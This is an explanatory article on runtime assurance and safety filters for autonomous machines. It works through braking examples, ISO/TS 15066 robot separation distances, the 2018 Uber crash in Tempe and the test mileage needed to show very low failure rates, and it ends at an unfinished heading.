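# Why runtime assurance became popular: machines near people, complex controllers and frequent software updates

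## What runtime assurance is and the reasons given for its rise

Runtime assurance is a control engineering method for keeping a machine safe when its controller has not been fully verified. A small mechanism sits between the controller and the machine's motors, brakes or control surfaces. It checks each command while the system runs, allows safe commands through unchanged, and modifies or replaces those that would make the machine unsafe. The controller may be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network, and the machine may be a car, an aircraft, a spacecraft or a walking robot.

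Traditionally, engineers analyse and test a controller until they are confident that it will never issue a dangerous command, and only then install it. This works well for a simple control law that a few equations describe, but badly for a very large program or for a neural network, whose behaviour comes out of training and was never written down by a programmer. With runtime assurance, engineers prove the safety of the mechanism instead of the controller, because the mechanism is small enough for this to be feasible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, explains the method and gives five reasons for its growing popularity, each of which depends on some detail of how the mechanism works.

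### The parts, and one control cycle

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which grew out of work on replacing control software while a system was running. The *primary controller* pursues the task and may be a human, program or learned model that nobody has verified to the level safety requires. The *backup controller* is simpler and only has to keep the system safe, for instance by braking as hard as possible. A *monitor* checks whether the system is about to leave the states from which the backup controller could still keep it safe, and a *switch* sends one of the two controllers' commands to the machine. Everything between the primary controller and the machine makes up the *safety filter*. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides the work of every such filter into two functions, monitoring and intervention. Some filters intervene by switching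 to a backup, others by adjusting the command.

*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes the Simplex cycle. Sensors take imperfect measurements of the machine and its surroundings, and software turns them into an internal model, which might include a car's position and speed. Both controllers use this model to calculate a command. The switch forwards the primary controller's command if it will keep the machine safe, and the backup controller's command if not. The chosen command goes to the actuators (the motors and brakes) and back into the model, because the next prediction has to start from the command the machine actually received. The cycle typically repeats many times a second.

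The fallback can be very simple. In the Simplex design Crenshaw built in a laboratory of remote-controlled cars, a car stopped when the camera system could not establish the car's position with enough confidence. Engineers have long protected critical systems by running several copies of a component, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies remain vulnerable to faults in their shared design, which are common in components that learn from data. A backup that works on a different and simpler principle is less likely to fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces.

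Hobbs and colleagues distinguish four terms for the work of gaining confidence in a system. *Verification* shows that a system meets its stated requirements. *Validation* assesses whether it meets its user's needs. If a car is required to stop a metre short of a wall and always does, it passes verification, but it fails validation if its owner bought it to dock against a loading bay. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system functions as intended. *Certification* is an authority's finding that the system conforms to the standards for its class. A primary controller can therefore be good without being verified; a skilled pilot, for example, is an unverified controller.

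### A car, a wall and two kinds of set

The monitor needs a precise definition of "safe", and it is not enough for a state to be in the *constraint set*, which contains every state that violates no safety rule at this moment. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall, and the only safety rule is that it must not hit the wall. Each state is a combination of position and speed. The constraint set includes the state in which the car is half a metre from the wall at motorway speed, even though the car is then certain to crash.

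The *safe set* is smaller. It contains the states from which the system can be kept within the constraint set for all future time. For the car this comes down to stopping distance. A car with speed v and steady braking b needs v² / (2b) to come to rest, so with a distance d in front of it the condition is

v² / (2b) ≤ d, or equivalently v ≤ √(2bd).

With braking of 5 m/s² and 40 m of room, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 5 × 40) = 20 m/s (72 km/h). With 10 m of room, it is 10 m/s. A car travelling at 25 m/s, 40 m from the wall, is in the constraint set but outside the safe set, because it needs 62.5 m to stop and would hit the wall at 15 m/s even if it braked fully at once. Hobbs and colleagues work the same example in units that make the braking equal to 1, with the wall at position zero, so the speed limit for a car at the negative position x₁ is √(−2x₁).

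The gap between the two sets makes a filter necessary. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that an unsafe command often does its damage later. If a car's steering angle doesn't match the bend for a fraction of a second, the car may still be on the road but no longer able to avoid running off it, so a monitor that waited for a rule to be broken would always act too late.

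Safety in this sense also depends on what the backup controller can do. Crenshaw describes a car 3 m from a wall and moving at 3 m/s, which is safe now but will hit the wall in a second if it keeps going. With brakes of 5 m/s², the car is inside the safe set because it can stop in 0.9 m. With much weaker brakes, it might not be. In the earlier example, halving the braking to 2.5 m/s² lowers the highest safe speed at 40 m from 20 to about 14 m/s, so the filter has to intervene at speeds that a better backup would have permitted. Engineers call an override that was not needed to prevent harm a *nuisance intervention*, and an overly conservative safe set produces many of them. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot that never moves stays collision-free in a static environment but that some customers would return it, so the hard part is finding a safe set large enough to be useful.

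### One step of a switching filter

Once the safe set is known, the switching algorithm described by Hobbs and colleagues is short. It predicts the state that the primary controller's command would produce one cycle later. If that state is in the safe set, the algorithm passes the command on. Otherwise, it discards the command and applies the backup controller's command from the present state.

Suppose the car is 42 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The car would cover 2.01 m in that time and reach 20.2 m/s. It would then need 40.8 m to stop but have only 39.99 m left. The filter therefore brakes now, while the car still has 2 m more than the 40 m it needs to stop. The table lists this step with some others.

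| Distance and speed now | Command for 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Room left | Room needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m, 20 m/s | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 m/s | 42.99 m | 40.80 m | command passes |
| 42 m, 20 m/s | accelerate at 2 m/s² | 20.2 m/s | 39.99 m | 40.80 m | filter brakes |
| 42 m, 20 m/s | hold speed | 20.0 m/s | 40.00 m | 40.00 m | command passes, just |
| 42 m, 20 m/s | brake at 5 m/s² | 19.5 m/s | 40.03 m | 38.03 m | command passes |

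The guarantee depends on the spare room staying constant during full braking. The car had 2 m to spare before braking (42 m of room, 40 m needed), and the last row shows that it still has 2 m to spare after a tenth of a second of full braking. The spare room is m = d − v² / (2b), and it does not change because the distance and the stopping distance both shrink by vt − bt²/2 during a time t of full braking. Full braking from a safe state therefore keeps the car in safe states until it stands still, where it can remain. Mathematicians call such a set of states *invariant*, because a system that starts inside it stays inside as long as the backup controller is in charge.

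If the car starts in the safe set, it will be in the set after every cycle. Each cycle, the filter either passes a command that it has found will keep the car in the set, or it brakes, and braking from a safe state leads to a safe state. Because the car only moves forwards, it also cannot have touched the wall between checks.

This argument does not depend on the primary controller. The car will not hit the wall whether that controller is an expert driver, a half-trained network or a random number generator. Crenshaw states the condition a designer must meet for this to hold: choosing the complex controller's command now must not prevent the simple controller from ensuring safety later. A bad primary controller still hurts performance, since the filter will override it constantly and the car will get little done.

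The guarantee depends on assumptions about the machine. The brakes must deliver 5 m/s², the distance reading must be correct, and the car must start in a state where braking can still prevent a crash. When engineers are unsure of a value, they use a range. If the road may be damp and the braking could be anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², a car at 20 m/s will stop after 40 to 50 m, so to be safe, the monitor must use 50 m. The same reasoning leads to the *reachable set*, which contains all states the system could be in after a given time, allowing for disturbances. The filter then requires the whole reachable set under the backup controller to stay clear of the wall.

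This proof also determines which components must be verified. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) lists two, the backup controller and the switching logic, and exempts the primary controller from formal verification. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of CPS* (2021) presents a variant that also relaxes the requirement on the backup controller. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup controller only proposes an escape manoeuvre, which the filter then simulates. If the proposal fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one Black-Box case study, neural networks imperfectly encode the collision-avoidance logic for groups of F-16 aircraft. Using the networks directly led to a collision, but with the filter the aircraft passed one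 another in a pattern resembling a roundabout.

A switch intervenes abruptly, a drawback partly visible in the table. If the primary controller holds 20 m/s, the switch does nothing until the car is 40 m from the wall, then applies emergency braking until the car stops at the wall. In practice designers add a buffer so that the car stops some distance short. They also have to decide when to return control to the primary controller. This can happen as soon as the danger condition clears, or only after some further condition is met, such as a human operator's consent. If control returns too readily, the filter may switch rapidly between the two controllers near the edge of the safe set, which engineers call chattering. Wabersich and colleagues write that the usual remedy is to keep the backup in control for a short minimum time, but that the primary controller is hardly ever used if this minimum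 is too long.

### One idea under many names

Engineers in different fields arrived at this arrangement repeatedly, often without knowing of one another. Hobbs and colleagues list active safety, emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution among the names for runtime assurance or its applications. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, runtime assurance is usually called shielding, because the filter protects the machine and its surroundings from the learner's experiments. The primary controller is also called the advanced, nominal, complex or unverified controller, and the backup is called the recovery, reversionary or safety controller.

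The research is divided as well as the vocabulary. Wabersich and colleagues trace three lines of research that tackled the same safety problem over several decades and developed relatively independently. Hsu and colleagues complain that the literature is fragmented and that authors sometimes reinvent what a neighbouring group already has. Terms are still used inconsistently. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) treat "safety filters" and Simplex as two rival kinds of runtime assurance, while other authors count Simplex as one kind of safety filter.

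Runtime assurance was invented independently more than once, which suggests that the need for it was real and arose in many places, since no single group could have persuaded all the others to adopt it. This history also makes its popularity hard to measure. Counting the papers or products labeled "runtime assurance" would miss examples such as a car with automatic emergency braking, which applies the idea even though its maker may never have heard the term.

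### Three pressures and two technical advances

Hobbs and colleagues attribute the rise of runtime assurance to "many factors" and list five. The first three are pressures that made engineers want it, and the last two are advances that made it practical, though the original list is not grouped.

Runtime assurance became popular for three reasons. The first is that mobile autonomous machines now work near people. Earlier ones worked in specialized, remote settings, where a wrong command was more likely to wreck equipment than to injure a passer-by. The second is that primary controllers are growing more complex, which makes traditional verification prohibitively difficult. The third is the wish to update complex software quickly without compromising safety or repeating an expensive verification.

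The argument about the car shows why runtime assurance would appeal to someone whose controllers are complex or frequently updated. A proof that does not depend on the primary controller gets no harder when that controller gains a million lines of code, and it still holds when the developers change them. Nearness to people is a reason to want strong safety guarantees, but it gives little reason to prefer one kind over another. A company could also respond by keeping its robots behind a fence, or by using only controllers simple enough to verify.

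The article's advice on when to use runtime assurance implies that the first two pressures have to act together. Runtime assurance adds cost and complexity, more components that can fail and more points of entry for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, and they say it may complicate a system needlessly if that system is not critical to safety or to its mission. That leaves machines whose failure would be serious and whose tasks only a complex controller can perform. If such machines became more common, demand for runtime assurance should have grown with them.

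The first of the two advances is fast onboard computation. A one-line formula describes the car's safe set, but for most machines nobody can write such a formula. The filter can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and check whether it reaches a known safe condition, such as standstill, without breaking a rule on the way. For the car at 20 m/s, the filter must simulate four seconds of braking within a tenth of a second, then repeat the simulation in the next cycle. Simulating a car on a straight line takes little computation, but simulating an aircraft manoeuvring near terrain takes a lot. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it only recently became tractable to run such predictions during operation for non-trivial systems.

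The other advance is that newer filters intervene more gently, correcting the command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. They commonly use a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, and allow only commands that keep it from decreasing faster than a permitted rate. The car would then begin to slow early and mildly. Researchers disagree about whether this eliminates the roughness of switching. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching filters and say the newer kind removes it, but Jäger and colleagues list chattering among the disadvantages of filters that optimize the command during operation. Jäger and colleagues object to Simplex because it limits the primary controller's freedom to what the backup's certified safe region allows.

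Besides the five reasons, Hobbs and colleagues mention that runtime assurance may also be able to bound the behaviour of machine learning. This is largely an acute case of the complexity problem, since rigorous guarantees for neural networks are often unattainable. Four years later, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reflects the same motive. It bases assurance during operation on the Simplex architecture and cites specialist discussions that recommended runtime enforcement as a complement to design-stage checks, particularly where realistic learning-based systems still cannot be completely verified. Hobbs and colleagues likewise warn that runtime assurance should raise confidence in safety but should not replace all confidence in the primary controller.

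The five reasons are the judgement of experienced practitioners. The article offers no measurements to support them, such as a survey of firms that adopted runtime assurance, a count of projects over time, or a comparison with firms that faced the same pressures and chose something else. It also says that runtime assurance is "emerging as the dominant approach" to safety in real autonomous systems, and supports this claim with a list of applications, from lane keeping to Auto GCAS, the system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when its pilot does not. The list shows that the method is used in many fields, but not that it is dominant.

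The first technical reports on Simplex, from the mid-1990s, already dealt with safe software upgrades. The need for such upgrades can therefore explain the later rise of runtime assurance only if that need grew. Advances made after the invention can explain why the method spread, but not why it was invented. The following sections test the reasons one at a time, beginning with the machines that now work among people.

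## Machines that move among people

Industrial robots traditionally worked inside fences. The only way in was a gate with an interlock, a switch that stopped the robot when someone opened the gate. ISO/TS 15066, the International Organization for Standardization's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, describes the traditional practice as allowing nobody into the operations area while the robot was active. Operators could also keep vehicles away from people. A mine operator could close a haul road to pedestrians, a test range could clear the airspace around an experimental aircraft, and a spacecraft already had nobody near it.

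Behind a barrier, the controller can fail without injuring anyone. A programming error may swing the arm into a workpiece, which costs the owner money and production time. Engineers can also limit the arm's reach mechanically. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* describes mechanical stops that restrict how far a joint can turn, so that the arm does no damage beyond that range even after an electrical or hydraulic fault. (RTLS stands for real-time locating system.)

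Like runtime assurance, the interlocked gate worked whatever the robot's program did, because its switch stopped the arm through a circuit outside the program's control. The switch only had to detect whether the gate was open. Engineers had to put the gate far enough from the arm that a person walking in quickly could not reach the arm before it stopped. They worked out this distance once, at installation, and then bolted the fence to the floor.

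A fence also keeps out people whose help the robot needs. ISO notes that, for this reason, companies often cannot automate operations that require human intervention. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* gives the example of fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. Some collars are harder to reach, so it makes sense for a robot and human workers to share the job. The study compares a layout with a fence, one with fixed sensors that keep the robot and workers apart, and one with a safety zone that changes as the robot works.

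### The distance a robot must keep

Without a fence, safety depends on where the people and the robot are, how fast they are moving and how quickly the robot can stop. These change from moment to moment, so the system has to keep recalculating them while the robot works. ISO/TS 15066 calls this *speed and separation monitoring*, one of four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. In the other three, the robot stands still while a person is near, a worker guides the arm by hand, or the robot moves gently enough that contact does not injure anyone.

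The central quantity is the *protective separation distance*, the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1.5 m/s. After a reaction time of 0.1 s, the brakes slow the arm at a steady 5 m/s², so it stops after another 0.3 s. The table shows the calculation for each term, with illustrative values for the last three.

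| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves before the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 + 0.3) s | 0.640 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.150 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 5) | 0.225 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | example value | 0.200 m |
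| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | example value | 0.050 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | example value | 0.010 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | sum | 1.275 m |

Half of the total comes from the person's own movement, because the person may walk towards the robot while it reacts and stops. In the general formula, this term, Sh, is the integral of the person's speed over the reaction and stopping times. If the sensors cannot measure that speed, designers use a constant. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives it as 1.6 m/s for separations above half a metre and 2.0 m/s for anything closer.

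The required distance shrinks quickly as the robot slows down, because a slower robot stops sooner and the person has less time to come closer. A long reaction time has the opposite effect:

| Robot speed | Reaction time | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1 s | 1.28 m |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.53 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 2.52 m |

Engineers can also use the formula to find the highest speed permitted at a given distance. With the worker 1 m away, the arm in the example may move at about 1.1 m/s. Below 0.46 m, the formula gives no permissible speed, because a person approaching at 2.0 m/s covers 0.2 m during the reaction time and the last three terms account for the other 0.26 m. The robot must then stop or move only slowly enough that contact would be harmless.

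At full speed, person and robot approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s, so they get 0.31 m closer with each extra tenth of a second of reaction time. The delay therefore has to be measured, and Bricher and Müller used a light bulb to do it. The robot's controller flashed the bulb, the camera software looked for the flash before it searched the image for a person, and the clock stopped when the arm had slowed to its permitted speed. The delay was longest when the flash came just after the camera had captured an image, because the software then had to repeat most of its steps. They ran the test for 300 seconds with each recognition method to estimate the worst case.

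Such a system is runtime assurance under another name. Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) describe one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*. Laser scanners measure the position and velocity of people and anything else that moves in the workspace. The system uses these measurements and the robot's reported position and velocity to compute the safe distance, then sends the robot a stop or restart command. In an overview of the method, Marvel and Norcross also place this function in external observer systems rather than in the robot.

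As with other safety filters, a small separate monitor is easier to verify than the robot's whole task program. According to Bricher and Müller, the evidence has to cover worst-case computing times and hardware faults, because both affect the delay used in the formula. Even a robot with a short, thoroughly verified program needs the monitor when people are near, because no analysis made before installation can establish where a worker will be standing at a given moment. Working near people therefore requires checks during operation, but it is not in itself a reason to distrust the controller.

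The monitor also causes nuisance interventions. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that existing systems cannot distinguish a worker from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down or stops for a cart delivering its parts. They propose using thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away in their tests, and allowing shorter distances for objects that cannot be injured. Close-range sensors are little help. A capacitive robot skin they mention detects obstacles at 2 to 5 cm, which is far too late for the arm in the example.

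Companies often avoid the continuous calculation by fixing the robot's speed at the lowest value that any position in the workspace requires. Bricher and Müller compared conventional safety technology with a system that adjusts the speed to the nearest body part, and found that the adjustable system shortened the work cycle by up to 15% in a screw-driving task. They describe their project as a feasibility study rather than a certified safety system, and they tested few people and few tasks, but the result gives a rough idea of how much a fixed limit can slow production.

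### From the factory to the street

The dates of safety standards show how industry came to accept people near robots. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, already defined collaborative operation. Szabo and colleagues were testing a proposed formula for separation distance in 2012, and ISO published the detailed specification in 2016. In February 2025, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of the part that covers complete robot installations, incorporated most of that specification. Separation distance now has its own normative annex, so it is part of the standard's requirements.

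The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only an application can be collaborative, since safety depends on the whole installation. An arm that is safe enough to work beside people may become dangerous when an integrator fits it with a sharp tool.

All of this concerns workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and the people allowed in are working adults. According to ISO's page for the standard, it does not cover service robots that the public can approach, household products, airborne uses or machines that carry people. Warehouses count as industrial environments, but the standard does not cover the hazards that arise when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, so a warehouse that uses such a machine needs other rules for those hazards.

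By the time ISO published the 2016 specification, cars with experimental automated driving systems were already on public roads. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group tested such cars in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto, and the Arizona cities of Tempe and Scottsdale. By March 2018 its fleet had driven one 11.2-mile (18 km) loop in Tempe about 50,000 times. Company records for the 18 months from September 2016 list 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, not counting the fatal one described below. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, usually from behind.

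These dates fit the claim by Hobbs and colleagues that autonomous machines had moved near people by 2022. They show the direction of the change but not its scale, because a standard can appear long before or long after large numbers of machines are in use.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h and was more than 100 m away. Braking at 7 m/s², the automated system's limit, would have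 stopped the car in about 28 m.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and other | neighbouring lane or stationary |
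| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking steadily across the road, as her successive positions would have shown. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or assumed she had a goal typical of the new class, such as following the lane. Uber's engineers had also made no provision for jaywalking pedestrians.

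The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second. This gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert her when the delay began. Uber said it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

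Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the one-second delay began and less than 4 m away when it ended. The Tempe police found that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m from its speed at the start of the delay. Brakes need a moment to build up force, so the car might not have stopped completely if it had braked then, but it would have been moving far more slowly when it reached the pedestrian.

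Volvo had built the car with a separate safety system that included forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both features switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. According to both companies, the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritize between commands if both systems tried to brake.

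Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle. Emergency braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 cases, it delayed the car enough for the pedestrian to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h. These results are optimistic because the company was assessing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds only up to 43 mph (69 km/h), almost exactly the car's speed at the time.

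Even so, the case for an independent layer does not depend on the exact score. The misclassifications, the one-second delay and the rule against hard braking were all in Uber's system, and none of them would have disabled Volvo's system, which had its own detection and braking rule. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety redundancy. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's functions available during automated driving, and the NTSB judged that this reduced the risk.

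A better primary controller might have saved her too. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made its own estimate after it knew exactly which event the software had to handle. An independent layer is most useful against faults that the developers have not yet found.

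The crash is weaker evidence that working near people leads companies to adopt runtime assurance. The car came from the factory with something close to a safety filter, and a developer testing on public roads turned it off. This was partly because nobody had designed a component to choose between two braking commands, as the switch does in the Simplex architecture. Without that component, an added safety layer may interfere with the primary controller instead of protecting against it.

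### Speed limits, closed areas and supervisors

Other measures can protect people near machines, and some are cheaper than a safety filter. A speed limit is enough when contact at that speed cannot injure anyone, or when the machine can always stop within the distance at which a person might appear. If someone could step out 5 m ahead of a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second's reaction time, the highest safe speed is about 20 km/h. That limit would be practical for a small delivery robot on a pavement but not for a car on a main road. Uber limited its test cars in Tempe to 45 mph (72 km/h), which is far too fast to protect people in this way.

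If only the primary controller's program enforces a machine's speed limit, a fault in that program can let the machine exceed it. A motor too weak to exceed the limit avoids this problem, as does a separate speed monitor, which is a very simple form of runtime assurance.

Restricting the operating area is enough when the owner can keep people out, as with a fenced cell or a closed mine road, but it achieves less when it only confines the machine. Hsu and colleagues use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. In Tempe, Uber's system could drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and Uber ruled out highways, heavy rain and accumulated snow. These limits made driving more predictable, but people could still cross the road.

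A human supervisor can be enough when the machine is slow, when trouble develops gradually, or when the work keeps the supervisor's attention. None of these conditions held in Tempe. At 72 km/h the car covered 20 m every second, and the operator's job was to watch a system that mostly drove without her help. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it.

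The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works, and criticized Uber for doing too little about it. A human supervisor therefore adds the most protection while the machine still makes frequent mistakes, and may add less as the machine improves and people have less reason to pay attention.

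These measures do not fully cover machines that are fast or heavy enough to kill, move in public places, and run for longer than a person can watch them closely. Runtime assurance is most attractive for these machines, but it still relies on restricting where they operate. The 1.6 m/s in the separation formula is a reasonable walking speed for adults in a factory. If a cyclist approached the robot arm at 5 m/s, the required distance would rise from about 1.3 m to 2.6 m, and a monitor still using 1.6 m/s would stop the arm too late.

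## Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

A developer could try to test a machine so thoroughly that it needs no safety filter. Whether this can work depends on how rare dangerous failures have to be. The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines this as a failure that nobody expects during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type.

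Engineers usually translate the phrase into less than one failure in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where this figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways. If these 100 kinds of failure together may cause at most about one accident in 10 million hours, each kind may occur only once in a billion hours.

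The figure is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a single kind of failure at this rate would still have about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### How long a test must run

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A failure-free test is convincing only if a system that missed the target would probably have failed during it. For a confidence level c, the test must therefore be long enough that a system with failure rate λ would pass with a probability of only 1 − c:

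e^(−λt) = 1 − c, which gives t = −ln(1 − c) / λ.

For 95% confidence, the required test time is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the failure rate. The table shows the result for a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

| Confidence | −ln(1 − c) | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 billion | 79,000 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.30 billion | 263,000 |
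| 95% | 3.00 | 3.00 billion | 342,000 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 4.61 billion | 525,000 |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but 10,000 copies would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) remark in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten at once. A single failure during the test raises the total test time needed for 95% confidence from 3.0 to 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a different program and, strictly speaking, must start counting test hours from zero again.

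The formula doesn't depend on how complicated the system is. A thermostat made from a bending metal strip would need the same 3 billion hours as an autopilot if testing were the only evidence. But engineers can understand the whole thermostat and calculate how it will behave, so they don't have to rely on testing alone. Complexity makes the problem worse because it weakens the evidence they can get from understanding and calculation.

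### Road deaths and robotaxi mileage

Road safety is a less demanding case because human drivers crash far more often than airliners. According to RAND, a US research organization, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013 and 2.3 million were reported injured, while Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries per 100 million miles. In 2016, RAND's Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they match this death rate. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the result as 275 million miles without a death, at 95% confidence. The formula above gives the same number, with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

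Uber's cars had driven about 560,000 miles on their Tempe loop by the time of the fatal crash. Even if they had driven that distance without a death, the record would have been compatible with a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

A test that allows no deaths would also often fail safe cars. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. A more realistic test would allow some deaths and cover more miles. The next table is based on the same reasoning, with each death treated as an independent random event.

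| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Observed deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 0 |
| 1 | 435 million | 0.23 |
| 3 | 711 million | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1,556 million | 0.64 |

Measuring how much better the cars are takes more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticizes all three for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism is fair for small counts, but it does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution.

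A robotaxi fleet's mileage can therefore show more about injuries than about deaths. If a fleet had driven 50 million miles and injured 20 people, its injury rate could be as high as 58 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence. The human rate is 77, so the mileage would be good evidence that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. If nobody had died, the same mileage would rule out only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, about five and a half times the human rate. A low injury rate would not by itself show that the death rate is low, because a fault that rarely takes effect may cause few injuries but very severe ones.

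Such a fleet could not show through testing that it meets aviation's target. It would have to drive for 3 billion hours on unchanged software. At 25 mph, that is 75 billion miles, or about as far as all Americans together drive in nine days.

Comparisons with human drivers must also be fair. Phil Koopman, who has written books on the safety of autonomous vehicles, criticizes common baselines in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Some comparisons count only crashes for which one party was mostly to blame, or only insurance claims that were paid. Others compare driving in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones. Koopman adds that a good average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another, as when a fleet might kill fewer passengers but more pedestrians.

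The formula also assumes that the cars, roads and traffic stay the same. Another participant in the same discussion agrees that they normally change but still finds the calculation useful, because it shows how little the evidence would prove even in the best case. This researcher and colleagues had reworked the RAND problem to ask how much the driving adds to a developer's existing confidence. That is closer to real practice, since nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage, but it raises the question of how strong that earlier confidence can be.

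### Simulation, debugging and good practice

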